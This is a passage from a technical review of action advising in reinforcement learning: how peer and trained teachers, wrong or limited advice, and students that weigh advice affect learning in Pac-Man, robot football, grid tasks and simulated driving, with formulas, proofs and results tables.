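The finding that weak teachers did no harm depends partly on the limit on advice. Even if the students' 1,000 games of Pac-Man averaged only 500 moves, the teacher's 1,000 pieces of advice covered 0.2% of the moves. Once the teacher has used up its advice, it can no longer interfere with a student that has overtaken it. The experiments therefore support a small amount of advice from a weak teacher, but they don't show what happens if such a teacher keeps giving advice.

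Torrey and Taylor also reported only the best threshold for each pair, so their results would omit any threshold at which a weak teacher did harm. But early advising, which has no threshold, did no harm either.

Heavier guidance can make a student look better than it is. Liang and Cruz trained an agent on the version of Ant that hides some of the robot's velocities, with guidance from a network trained on the ordinary version. The agent averaged a reward of about 2,500 per episode with this guidance, but only about 1,400 without it. The agent then taught new students the same task, and its advice still helped them considerably.

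### Peers that advise each other

Two beginners can teach each other if a teacher only has to know more than the student does in one state. Da Silva and colleagues say this should work when one agent has already explored a region that is new to another, when an agent joins a team that has been learning for some time, or when one agent has a less efficient learning method than its teammates.

Each agent can be both teacher and student in this method. As an agent gains experience of a state, it becomes less likely to ask for advice there and more likely to answer a teammate's request. The student takes the action that most of the responding teammates recommend, and explores as usual if nobody answers.

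The probability of answering is

$$P_{\text{give}} = 1 - (1+\upsilon_g)^{-\Psi(s)}$$

where υ*_g* is a positive constant and Ψ(*s*) is the adviser's confidence in the state. In the simpler version, Ψ(*s*) is log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of times the adviser has visited the state. The table shows the probabilities for the constants used in the experiments, which were 0.5 for both asking and answering.

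| Visits to the state | Chance of asking | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% |
| 16 | 20% | 80% |
| 64 | 4% | 91% |

The other version also considers how much the choice of action matters:

$$\Psi(s) = \sqrt{n}\;\big|\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)\big|$$

With the constant for answering set to 1.5, an adviser that has visited a state 16 times answers with a probability of 84% if the gap between its Q-values is 0.5, and 17% if the gap is 0.05.

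They tested both versions in Half Field Offense, with three attackers that all started from scratch. The goalkeeper used the strategy of the team that won the 2012 RoboCup simulation league. Each agent could ask for advice 1,000 times and give it 1,000 times, enough to guide an agent through about 10 successful attacks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the agents received no advice during tests.

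From about episode 1,400 until the end, agents using the version with the Q-value gap scored significantly more goals than agents without advice, and they used less than 40% of their budget. The version based on visits alone was significantly better than no advice from episode 1,400 to 1,900 and again after 4,000. The benefit probably took this long to appear because the agents first had to learn something worth passing on.

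In the same task, ordinary importance advising gave each agent a teammate as its fixed teacher. Between about 100 and 750 episodes, teams using this method scored significantly fewer goals than teams without advice. They also used up their whole advice budget in that period, and afterwards the difference disappeared.

When the students announced their intended actions, the teachers could skip tips that would have changed nothing, so the budget lasted longer. The visit-based methods then achieved the same performance with fewer tips. With importance advising, however, the teachers gave more misleading tips over a longer time. Those teams performed significantly worse than teams without advice after about 2,700 episodes, and they finished at a lower level. When students had not announced their actions, the teachers ran out of tips sooner, which limited the harm.

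In another test, one of the three agents was already trained. Importance advising still did harm between about 120 and 650 episodes, because the two beginners also gave advice. Even the method based on visits alone was worse than no advice between 100 and 400 episodes, but it was always better after 1,750. The version that also used the Q-value gap was never significantly worse than no advice in this test.

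### Agents that learn how to teach

*Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, trains agents to find their own advising rules instead of using one written by the experimenters, such as visit counts. The method, LeCTR, alternates between two phases. In one, two agents learn a task from scratch and advise each other using their current advising policies. In the other, reinforcement learning improves those policies based on how much the advice helped the agents learn.

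An agent uses its own observation and Q-values to decide whether to ask for advice. Its teammate sees the same information, plus the teammate's own Q-values for the student's situation. The teammate can give no advice or suggest any action, including one it would never take itself.

The teacher's reward was critical. When Omidshafiei and colleagues rewarded teachers with the team's score in the task, the teachers learned to name the best action every time. The teams scored well with advice but badly once it was turned off, because the students had not learned to act alone. The final version gives the teacher a reward of 1 if the student's estimate of future reward is above a threshold after the advised move, and 0 otherwise.

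The table compares LeCTR with earlier rules in three small games for two agents, and shows the average value of the policies that the agents ended up with. In the repeated game, the agents choose between two actions five times in a row. In Hallway and Room, they earn a reward by reaching opposite ends of a corridor or a room, and each sees only its own position.

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
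|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising by a trained teammate | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance advising by a trained teammate | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Visit counts | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Visit counts and Q-value gap | 1.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LeCTR | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The visit-based rules had succeeded in robot football but gave no clear benefit here. LeCTR did better than advice from trained teammates, even though its agents were beginners.

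Experts can fail so badly in the repeated game because each one advises its teammate to play the action it plays itself. The team earns 1 point if agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, 0.1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if both play the same action. A trained agent 1 plays A, so it advises agent 2 to play A, and a trained agent 2 likewise advises agent 1 to play B. The students then play the reverse and earn 0.1 per round. Their final value of 0.45 is a tenth of the best possible value, and it was the same in all 50 runs.

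The students can't correct this mistake by learning from their reward. If either of them changes its action alone, the team earns nothing, so the advice looks right to each of them. LeCTR avoids the mistake because its teachers can learn to advise the opposite of what they would do themselves.

The same freedom helps when the agents have different action sets, which Torrey and Taylor's kind of advice doesn't allow. In a version of Room, one agent's actions were rotated, so the number that meant "up" to its teammate meant another direction to it. With importance advising or mistake correcting, the agents then learned nothing. They learned fastest with LeCTR under every rotation, and advising based on visit counts worked reasonably well.

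LeCTR takes a lot of training, because the agents have to learn the task again and again before they can teach it well. That training is easier to justify if the advising policies also work on other tasks. In one test, policies trained on one version of Room raised the area under the learning curve from 24 to 68 in a mirrored version. The method is also sensitive to the teacher's reward. When the reward was based on any of five other measures of learning progress, agents in Hallway ended up between 0.13 and 0.25, well below the 0.56 they reached with no advice.

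### Teams with different experience

İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana adapted peer advice to neural networks in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measured familiarity by the error between two networks instead of the visit count. Three agents had to cover three landmarks on a 10-by-10 grid as quickly as possible. A score of 1 means the agents performed as well as a team of hand-written experts.

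One team combined a beginner, a half-trained agent from a team that scored 0.45, and a well-trained agent from a team that scored 0.91. The best advice setting, importance advising with 10,000 tips, raised this team's area under the learning curve by only about 2%, which was not significant. Final scores were almost the same with and without advice.

The other team had three half-trained agents, each trained with the landmarks and starting positions in a different part of the grid. Early advising with 5,000 tips raised the area by about 7% and the final score from 0.86 to 0.89, and both differences were significant. Importance advising gave almost no benefit. The gains are small, and each comes from only 10 runs. Still, three mediocre agents with different experience gained more from each other than a mixed team gained from a member close to expert level.

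### Sharing experiences instead of advice

An adviser that is still learning may recommend an action for bad reasons, and the student sees only the recommendation. Castagna had agents share what happened to them instead. The method, Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning, works as follows:

1. Each agent stores its recent moves. For every move it records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and how uncertain it was at the time.
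2. Every few hundred episodes, the agent with the lowest average uncertainty becomes the teacher for that one exchange.
3. Every other agent calculates its own uncertainty about the teacher's stored moves and picks those on which it is much less certain than the teacher was.
4. It trains on these moves with its usual learning rule, as if it had made them itself.

The student thus sees a bad action together with its bad result, so it can learn from the teacher's mistakes. But unlike Torrey and Taylor's students, these agents have to represent states in the same way and use a learning rule that can learn from other agents' actions.

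Castagna compared the method with no transfer, with a peer-advice method based on the one by İlhan and colleagues, and with advice from trained experts. The method helped most in a hard version of Half Field Offense, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. Teams using it scored up to 2.5 times as many goals as teams that shared nothing, although each student received only 100 moves every 400 episodes. Expert advice worked better still, but its lead had shrunk considerably by the end of the 20,000 episodes. Castagna did not run the peer-advice method here because agents would have had to send each other their states up to 30 million times.

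In Cart-Pole and a game in which two teams of predators compete for prey, students with expert advisers started far ahead but then levelled off, and the agents without an expert eventually passed them. Castagna attributes the poor results to the threshold that decided when a student asked for advice, so the experts themselves may not have held the students back.

Sharing failed in a simulation of 200 shared taxis in Manhattan, where four agents each controlled a different zone. All the methods did slightly worse than no transfer, and expert advice did worst. Each agent learns from the requests in its own zone, so another agent's experience may not apply.

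### When peers share a mistake

Most of these methods let an agent teach when it is familiar with a state. Familiarity is easy to measure, but an agent can visit a state many times and still do the wrong thing there.

Suppose three football agents have each met the same situation 64 times. A few lucky early goals taught all of them to shoot, although passing would lead to goals more often. A fourth agent joins the team and asks for advice. Under the visit-based rule, each of the three answers with 91% probability, and every answer is "shoot". If they keep making the same mistake, their confidence rises further. The version that uses the Q-value gap doesn't help, because agents that overvalue shooting also have a large gap.

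A majority vote corrects errors only if the advisers make different ones. If three advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time when they err independently, but only 60% when they always err together. Peers that learn the same task by the same rule are likely to share some errors, and each piece of advice makes their experiences more alike.

The newcomer's own reward gives it some protection from bad advice, because it learns that shooting often fails. It also asks for advice less often as it gains experience. But it learns nothing about passing until it tries a pass, and the repeated game above shows that reward can even reinforce a shared mistake.

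da Silva and colleagues call their own measure, the number of visits, a very coarse estimate of how good a policy is. İlhan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's experience depends on the teammates it had at the time, so the agent may know a state well and still give advice that doesn't suit its current team.

Castagna demonstrated another weakness of measuring familiarity from the state alone. Agents in the predator game stayed in one state and repeated the same action 250 times, then switched to a different action. A measure based only on the state still rated it as familiar after the switch, even though the agents had never tried the new action there. Castagna's own measure covers the action as well as the state, and it registered the change. It can show that an agent has never tried to pass, but not that passing is better.

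In the predator game, performance generally fell when students took 5,000 moves per exchange instead of 500. Castagna suspects that the agent with the lowest uncertainty had sometimes only revisited states where there was nothing to learn.

None of these experiments measured whether peers reinforce shared mistakes. The researchers recorded rewards, goals, learning speed and budget use, but not how often confident advisers agreed on a wrong action. Shared mistakes could explain the early losses in robot football, but so could advisers making different mistakes. İlhan and colleagues could have checked directly by comparing each piece of advice with the choice of the hand-written experts they had for their grid.

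## What wrong advice does to the student

The immediate harm from following a wrong tip is a few wasted moves or a lost game. Whether the damage lasts depends on how the student learns afterward. If the student keeps its Q-values in a table and never stops trying every action, a limited number of bad tips can't permanently mislead it. This guarantee doesn't extend to students that use neural networks.

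### Why a limited amount of bad advice wears off

*Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Zhan and Taylor, 2015) proves that Q-learning and Sarsa converge to the optimal Q-values even if a teacher gives bad advice, as long as the amount of advice is finite. This is because once the advice ends, the student is an ordinary learner with unusual starting Q-values, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values from any starting point.

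For Q-values in a table, the proof needs these conditions:

- The student tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- A student that uses Sarsa must also explore less and less, so that in the end it always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A learning rate of 1/*n* on the *n*-th update meets the second condition. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the student can correct an error of any size. The sum of the squares converges to about 1.64, so the effect of random fluctuations shrinks to zero.

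The first condition matters most for advice. A finite number of tips can't violate it, because endless practice follows, but unlimited advice can. Zhan and Taylor point out that the student still converges under unlimited advice if it keeps trying every action, but a student that always obeys the same wrong tip never tries the alternatives. This happened to the corridor student that stored "left" for state B and always obeyed it.

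The guarantee also sets no time limit. Suppose a state has four actions, and the best one has a low Q-value because it failed the first time. A student with ε at 0.05 picks that action by chance on 1.25% of visits to the state, or once in 80 visits on average. If the state comes up once every ten games, the student needs about 800 games to try the action again.

Zhan and Taylor extended the result to students that compute Q-values as a weighted sum of features, under further assumptions about the features and the exploration. They also argued that finite advice can't change the asymptotic performance of any algorithm that converges. This second proof is weaker because it treats an algorithm as converged once its Q-values barely change, and a student can stop changing while its policy is still poor. For example, Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man students had stopped learning to use power pellets,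 but a teacher improved them.

### What bad tips cost in a chain and in Pac-Man

Zhan and Taylor tested their results in two tasks. The first is a chain of 50 states, in which the student starts at one end and has to reach the other. It can move left or right and loses a point at every step. Each teacher could give 1,000 tips, and the results are averages of 300 trials. The optimal teacher always advised "right", the worst always advised "left", and the random teacher advised each half the time.

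The second task was Pac-Man, again with 1,000 tips but with 30 trials. The students used Sarsa with 7 features. The table shows the reward at the end of training and the total reward during training.

| Teacher | Chain: final | Chain: total | Pac-Man: final | Pac-Man: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal or nearly so | −54.0 | −29,007 | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| Random | −54.6 | −41,671 | 3,650 | 313,151 |
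| Worst | −54.3 | −43,965 | 3,775 | 307,926 |
| None | −54.1 | −42,355 | 3,767 | 318,073 |

All four groups learned the best policy in the chain. The shortest route takes 49 moves, but the students made 10% of their moves at random, and half of those went the wrong way. As a result, they advanced 0.9 states per move on average and needed about 54 moves.

Correct advice improved the students' totals over the course of learning by about 13 points per tip, while the worst advice worsened them by only about 1.6. Even random advice was slightly better than none. Mistakes do little harm in the chain task because one move to the right undoes one move to the left.

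In Pac-Man, correct advice raised the total by 7.5%, random advice lowered it by 1.5%, and the worst advice lowered it by 3.2%. But the final scores didn't follow the quality of the advice. Students given the worst advice finished highest, and those given random advice finished about 100 points below the others.

The worst teacher in Pac-Man also did less harm than it could have, because it didn't interfere with the student's good moves. It gave advice only when the student was about to make a mistake, and the advice replaced that mistake with a worse one.

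The Pac-Man results agree with the theory but don't strictly test it, because the students kept fixed learning and exploration rates, which break the second and third conditions.

### Early mistakes in neural networks

Early training can leave a neural network less able to learn later. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* attributes the success of early advising with neural networks to the strong influence of early data. If so, wrong advice probably also has more effect when it comes early.

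In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) use the term primacy bias for an agent's tendency to overfit early experience. They produced an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run. They let the agent collect 100 moves, updated its networks 100,000 times on those moves alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent never recovered, even after almost a million new moves.

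In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent that made nine updates per move, and it learned the task badly. A fresh agent given the first agent's stored moves learned quickly, which showed that the first agent had collected the data it needed but could no longer learn from it.

One remedy is to reset part or all of the agent's networks to random values at regular intervals while keeping the stored moves. Resets raised a robust average of scores from 501 to 656 across a set of simulated control tasks. They might also help an advised student erase what it wrongly concluded from bad advice while keeping the record of what happened when it followed that advice.

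Researchers disagree about the cause. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that recent work has moved away from early overfitting towards measurable causes, such as network units that no longer respond to any input. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measured plasticity, a network's ability to fit new data, in three simulated control tasks with added noise. Agents lost plasticity fastest early in training, but in the hardest noisy settings the main failure was that Q-values grew out of control.

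Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier work that traces the primacy bias to this kind of runaway growth, which starts when the early data covers too few actions. Advice could make the coverage worse, because a teacher that recommends the same action on every visit to a state keeps the other actions out of the student's data, whether its advice is right or wrong.

Early training can also delay learning without preventing it. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others, then continued with reinforcement learning. The more unequal the digit frequencies were in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits, though it did learn them.

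None of these experiments involved a teacher. They show that early data can have lasting effects, but they don't show that a realistic amount of wrong advice has such effects. Nikishin and colleagues trained their agent on its first 100 moves far harder than anyone would in practice.

### A bound on the student's regret

Convergence concerns the end of training. Regret measures the losses on the way there. It is the reward that an agent loses over *T* steps compared with acting optimally:

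$$\Delta(T) = \lambda^* T - R(T)$$

Here λ\* is the best possible average reward per step, and *R*(*T*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect. If the best average is 2 points and the agent collects 1,700 points in 1,000 steps, its regret is 300.

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, derived an upper limit on the regret of a student with several teachers. The student learns as follows:

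1. The teachers vote on the best action in each state, and the student stores the winning action.
2. In round *i*, the student follows the stored advice with probability β*ᵢ* and its own policy otherwise.
3. After each round, an existing algorithm called REGAL.C uses all the data so far to estimate how the environment works. It picks the most favourable model that fits the data and computes the best policy for it.
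4. The student starts the next round with this policy and a smaller β*ᵢ*.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's regret is

$$\Delta(T) = O\left((1-\beta+\rho\beta)\,H|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log\frac{|A|T}{\delta}}\right)$$

|*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and *H* limits how much better it can be to start in one state than in another. The regret ratio ρ is the teachers' regret divided by the regret of REGAL.C without a teacher. The weight of the advice is β. The *O* means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

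Only the first bracket depends on the advice. It is a weighted average of 1, for learning alone, and ρ, for following the teachers. When β is 0.5, the bracket equals 0.6 for good teachers with a ρ of 0.2 and 2 for bad teachers with a ρ of 3.

The ratio ρ also changes with time. A suboptimal teacher loses about the same amount at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to *T*, while the limit on REGAL.C's regret grows only a little faster than the square root of *T*. The teacher therefore compares worse as *T* grows. A student that always gave it half the control would never stop losing reward, so the student has to rely on advice less as it learns.

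Zhan and colleagues conclude that good teachers help students and bad teachers hurt them. Their upper bound on the student's regret doesn't by itself prove that bad teachers hurt, because a student whose regret can't exceed 200 may still have less regret than one whose regret can't exceed 100. To prove it, they would need a lower bound on the regret of students with bad teachers.

Another problem is that Zhan and colleagues define β as the smallest of the β*ᵢ*. In their experiments, β*ᵢ* was 0.5*ⁱ* over ten rounds, so β was about 0.001. The factor is then practically the same for perfect teachers (0.999) and teachers with a ρ of 3 (1.002).

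The proof also subtracts one upper bound from another, which isn't valid in general. Bounding the teachers' share of the regret directly would use the largest β*ᵢ*, which is 0.5 here, and would give a factor of about 2.5 for the bad teachers. The two methods agree only if β*ᵢ* is the same in every round.

### Negative transfer

Zhan and colleagues use the same ratio to define negative transfer. For a teacher's policy π₁ and a student's policy π₂, they calculate

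$$\rho(\pi_1,\pi_2,T) = \frac{\lambda^* T - R^{\pi_1}(T)}{\lambda^* T - R^{\pi_2}(T)}$$

Transfer is negative if the ratio is above 1, meaning the teacher would earn less reward than the student over the same *T* steps, and positive otherwise. Checking this requires running the teacher on the student's task, which can take a lot of resources.

The definition compares the two agents' performance, not the student's performance with and without help. Suppose a teacher loses 2 points at every step, while a student alone loses 10 points at each of the first 100 steps and none after. Over 100 steps, the ratio of the teacher's loss to the student's is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Over 1,000 steps it is 2,000/1,000, or 2, so transfer counts as negative. Yet a student that followed the teacher only for the first 100 steps would have lost 800 fewer points in that time.

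Over 1,000 games, Torrey and Taylor's 16-feature Pac-Man teachers would score lower than untaught 7-feature students, so by the ratio their advice is negative transfer. Yet 7-feature students learned faster when these teachers corrected their mistakes. It is more useful to test whether advice leaves the student worse off than it would have been alone.

Zhan and colleagues made that comparison in three tasks:

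- **Combination Lock:** the agent has to choose the right action in a whole row of states to reach the one that pays.
- **Grid World:** the agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms, and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time.
- **Block Dude:** the agent has to pick up blocks and put them in the right places to reach a goal.

The students had ten teachers, all optimal, all random or all as bad as possible. The results are averages over 10 trials. With optimal teachers, students performed about as well as the optimal policy from the start. With random or worst teachers, they did worse than students that used REGAL.C alone, but still learned to act optimally. An older method that only chooses among the teachers' policies learned nothing when all the teachers were very poor.

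These results are stronger evidence of harm than the bound. They are also consistent with the convergence proofs, since the bad teachers slowed the students' learning but did not prevent it.

### How many errors a student can tolerate

Most teachers are neither perfect nor as bad as possible. Cruz and colleagues tested how the share of wrong advice affects students in their table-cleaning task, where some mistakes end the episode with a penalty of 1 point. They varied three probabilities:

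- **Frequency, *L*:** the probability that the student gets advice at a given step.
- **Consistency, *C*:** the probability that the advice is correct.
- **Obedience, *O*:** the probability that the student follows it.

The experiment used 100 students for each setting and compared their rewards over the first 500 episodes. When the teacher gave advice 25% of the time, students whose advice was 75% correct did not do significantly better than students without a teacher. Students whose advice was 80% correct also performed about the same as those without a teacher, while those at 95% came close to students whose advice was always right. Most of the benefit therefore appeared between 80% and 95% accuracy.

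The length of the task helps explain this. The short route has 23 states, so a student that gets advice in 25% of states receives about six tips on the way. The chance that all six are right is 26% if each tip is right 80% of the time, and 74% if each is right 95% of the time. Many wrong tips end the episode, and the others waste moves.

More frequent advice did not make up for errors. Students averaged rewards above 0.5 at every frequency above the original 25% when the advice was always correct, but when it was 75% correct, their rewards tended to fall slightly as the teacher gave more of it.

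With unreliable teachers, students that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than students that followed all of it. With a perfect teacher, following all of it was better, though students that followed a quarter still did far better than students without a teacher.

A simple calculation shows why. The shares of all moves that follow correct and wrong advice are

$$\text{correct: } L\,C\,O \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } L\,(1-C)\,O$$

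With a frequency of 25%, a consistency of 80% and full obedience, the student follows correct advice on 20% of its moves and wrong advice on 5%. If obedience drops to 25%, these shares fall to 5% and 1.25%, so the ratio is still four to one. The student avoids most of the wrong advice but also loses most of the correct advice, as it would if the teacher gave advice less often. To improve the ratio, the student would have to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

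How many errors a student can tolerate also depends on how much harm each one does. In the 50-state chain, where a wrong move is easy to undo, advice that was right half the time did no harm. In the open grid of *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, advice started to help somewhere between 40% and 60% accuracy, even though every wrong tip was the worst action available. In the cleaning task, where one mistake can end the episode, advice that was 80% accurate was barely enough for the student to do as well as it would have without advice. The experiments differ in other ways too, so these figures can't be compared precisely.

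### Errors that repeat

Cruz and colleagues made each tip wrong with a fixed probability, whatever the state. A student that returned to a state would therefore get the right tip there most of the time.

A trained teacher has a fixed policy, so if it is wrong in a state, it gives the same wrong tip there every time. Suppose a student gets advice ten times in each of 50 states. If each tip independently has an 80% chance of being right, almost every state gets mostly correct tips, and the chance of ten wrong tips in one particular state is about one in ten million. If the teacher is instead always right in 40 states and always wrong in the other 10, its tips are also 80% correct overall, but the student gets ten wrong tips in each of those 10 states.

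In states it never visited, the short-route specialist in the cleaning task still has its random initial Q-values, so it would recommend the same arbitrary action, out of seven, each time the student visited a given state. Because these errors repeat, a developer can't use tests with random errors to measure how much damage a particular teacher's blind spots would do.

Where the teacher's errors occur matters more than how many there are. If the student rarely enters the states that the teacher gets wrong, the advice is almost perfect in practice. If one of those states lies on the only route to the goal, wrong advice there can prevent the student from completing the task, at least while the student follows it.

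Voting doesn't help if a teacher always makes the same error in one kind of situation, just as it doesn't help among peers that share a mistake. The students in Liang and Cruz's work combine five stored tips by voting, but in that situation all five would be wrong.

Storing advice can also turn a random error into a repeated one. In the method of Zhan and colleagues, the student stores the result of one vote per state, so random advice becomes a set of fixed instructions, most of which are wrong.

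Repeated wrong advice does the most harm when the student always follows it, or would rarely find the better action without help, because the student's own rewards are then unlikely to correct the errors.

### Flawed advice written by a language model

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, tested a teacher whose errors were confined to one part of a task. The teacher was a set of rules rather than a trained agent. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rules from a description of the task, and a program applied them to recommend actions.

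In the main task, the agent has to find a key, pick it up, unlock a door, put down the key and fetch a box from the next room. It gets a reward only if it completes the whole task. Kadkol and Wong divided the teacher's rules into eight skills, such as walking to the door or picking up the key. They started with rules that solved the task perfectly and then replaced one or two skills with random actions.

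The student used a neural network to estimate Q-values. At first it followed the teacher on 25% of its moves, made another 25% at random and chose the rest itself. The shares of advised and random moves gradually fell to 2.5% each.

Kadkol and Wong also gave the student a head start. They trained a network to imitate the teacher, let it play, and measured how much reward followed from each situation. They then gave every action in a situation the same starting Q-value, based on that reward, so the student began with an idea of which situations were promising but no preference for the teacher's actions.

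The table shows four cases in which one skill was random. The highest possible reward is about 1, and the results are averages of five runs.

| Skill replaced with random actions | Reward from following the rules alone | How the student learned |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.88 | Reached about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Opening the door | 0.88 | Reached about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
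| Walking to the door | 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | 0.2 | Much slower, with a similar reward only near the end |

A student without a teacher earned almost nothing throughout. The effect of wrong advice depended heavily on which skill the teacher had wrong. An agent that acts at random next to the key will soon pick it up by accident, but random steps seldom lead across a room to the box. When the teacher was wrong about the way to the door or the box, the student ended up better than the teacher.

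When two of the teacher's skills were random, most students still reached a high reward within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest students were those whose teacher had random skills for reaching the door and the box. Their reward levelled off at about 0.6 and varied a lot between runs.

Kadkol and Wong also tried a more direct head start, training the student on the teacher's actions from successful episodes before it began to practise. These students did well at first because they reproduced the teacher's behaviour, but their reward fell almost to zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, it had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 with one random skill, and to about 0.2 in the worst case with two.

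Kadkol and Wong think that new updates overwrote the copied behaviour before the student had learned to make up for the missing skill. Errors in the advice may not fully explain the collapse in reward, which happened even when the random skill hardly affected the teacher's performance. The reward also dipped at first in an easier task without deliberately damaged advice. The student had trained only on actions the teacher took, so its Q-values for other actions were unreliable.

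The language model also made mistakes of its own when its rules could use only what the agent sees. Some rules made the agent walk in circles or switch back and forth between the same few actions. These errors repeat because a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the agent sees the same view. A student that follows the rules on only some of its moves can break out of such a loop.

The successful students had both a head start and advice during practice, so this comparison can't separate the benefits of the two. It was also easy for flawed advice to look good in this task, because a student alone almost never reached the reward and the teacher only had to bring it there occasionally. In the cleaning task, students could learn without help, and advice that was wrong one time in five was enough to cancel the benefit of having a teacher.

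## How a student can judge and discount advice

A student that follows only a fixed share of the advice, as in the table-cleaning experiments, ignores correct and wrong tips at the same rate. To do better, it must decide when to listen, and it can base that decision on its own progress, the teacher's results, or each adviser's record.

### Reducing the teacher's influence over time

The simplest method is to phase out the teacher's influence on a schedule, as was done with action masks and stored tips. This requires no information about the teacher, but the designer has to guess how fast the student will learn. The student loses useful help if the influence fades too early and keeps repeating the teacher's mistakes if it fades too late.

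Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, tie the fading to the student's safety instead. Their student learns to change lanes on a simulated highway. The teacher learned in a simpler environment that rewarded it only for moving, so it can drive but has never practised the student's task. At every step, the student incurs a cost if it is too close to another vehicle:

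$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{1.2\,v}\right)$$

Here *d* is the gap in metres and *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, any gap under 24 metres has a cost, and a gap of 18 metres costs 0.25. The student drives until the cost exceeds a threshold τ, and then the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After every 4,000 steps, the threshold changes:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat r)$$

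*r̂* is the share of recent steps on which the teacher was driving, and *r\** is a reference share. Huang and colleagues tried four values for *r\**, and 5% worked best. With *r\** at 5%, the threshold falls by 0.10 if the teacher drove on 25% of recent steps, so the teacher takes over sooner. If the teacher drove on 1%, the threshold rises by 0.02 and the student gets more freedom.

In medium traffic, the teacher alone earned a reward of 30.4 and crashed in 1% of test episodes. The untrained student earned 16.3 and crashed in 75%. After training with the teacher's help, the student earned 47.3 and crashed in 1%, so the help did not limit the student to the teacher's reward. With a fixed intervention setting instead of the adaptive threshold, the student earned almost the same reward (47.0) but crashed in 6% of episodes.

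The rule needs a cost signal at every step, and that signal measures how much danger the student is in, not whether the teacher would do better. A teacher that handled close traffic badly would still take over there. A high threshold can also reinforce itself, because it makes interventions rare and rare interventions raise it further, even if the student's driving has got worse.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the total reward can differ between the teacher and student driving together and the teacher driving alone. The limit tightens as the teacher intervenes more. But with their discount factor of 0.99 and five actions, the limit excludes no possible result unless the teacher's effective share of control is above about 99.4%, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

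### Following the teacher only where its results are better

A student can also check whether the teacher actually does better than it would do itself. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TADPO*, store recordings of a teacher's driving together with the rewards that followed. The student trains half on these recordings and half on its own driving. This is copying rather than ordinary advice, but the student copies an action only if it passes a test based on reward:

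$$\hat\Delta = R - V(s) \qquad\qquad L = \max\big(0,\; \min(\rho,\, 1.5)\,\hat\Delta\big)$$

*R* is the return, the discounted total reward the teacher collected from this point on. *V*(*s*) is the student's estimate of the return it would get from the same state by acting on its own. The ratio ρ is the student's probability of choosing the teacher's action divided by the teacher's probability of choosing it. Training adjusts the student to increase *L*.

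Suppose the teacher's return was 8. If the student expects 10, the difference is −2, so *L* is 0 and the student ignores the teacher's action. If the student expects 5, the difference is 3 and the student uses the action. If the teacher chose it with probability 0.4 and the student would choose it with probability 0.1, ρ is 0.25 and *L* is 0.75, and training makes the action more likely. Once the student's probability passes 0.6, ρ is above 1.5 and clipping holds *L* at 4.5, so the recording has no further effect on that action. This stops the student from overcommitting to an action it has already learned.

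The student's expectation has to reflect its own ability, so Wu and colleagues don't update the part of the network that estimates *V* while the student trains on the teacher's recordings.

They tested the method on off-road driving in a simulated desert. The teacher followed a route with a point every 6 metres, which a planning program took about two seconds to compute for each control step. The student's route had a point only every 80 metres, and it had to find its own way around ditches and obstacles, but it needed just 0.002 seconds per step. The table shows how often each driver reached the goal on 8 to 15 test routes of each kind.

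| Method | Steep slopes | Obstacles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the detailed route | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| TADPO | 75% | 85% | 67% |
| Learning Q-values from the teacher's recordings | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning plus copying the teacher everywhere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying the teacher in states the student reached | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

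For a test on a real two-ton vehicle, Wu and colleagues trained another student in a simulated forest, with a route point every 20 metres. Without further training, the student drove the vehicle around an 800-metre course, averaging 0.45 metres from the planned path. On a 120-metre course with traffic barrels, it got 71% of the way on average over 12 runs. Wu and colleagues tested no other method on the vehicle. They report that learning from the teacher only when the difference is positive made training more stable, but their comparison includes no version of the method that lacks only this condition. The simulated results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole method than for this condition.

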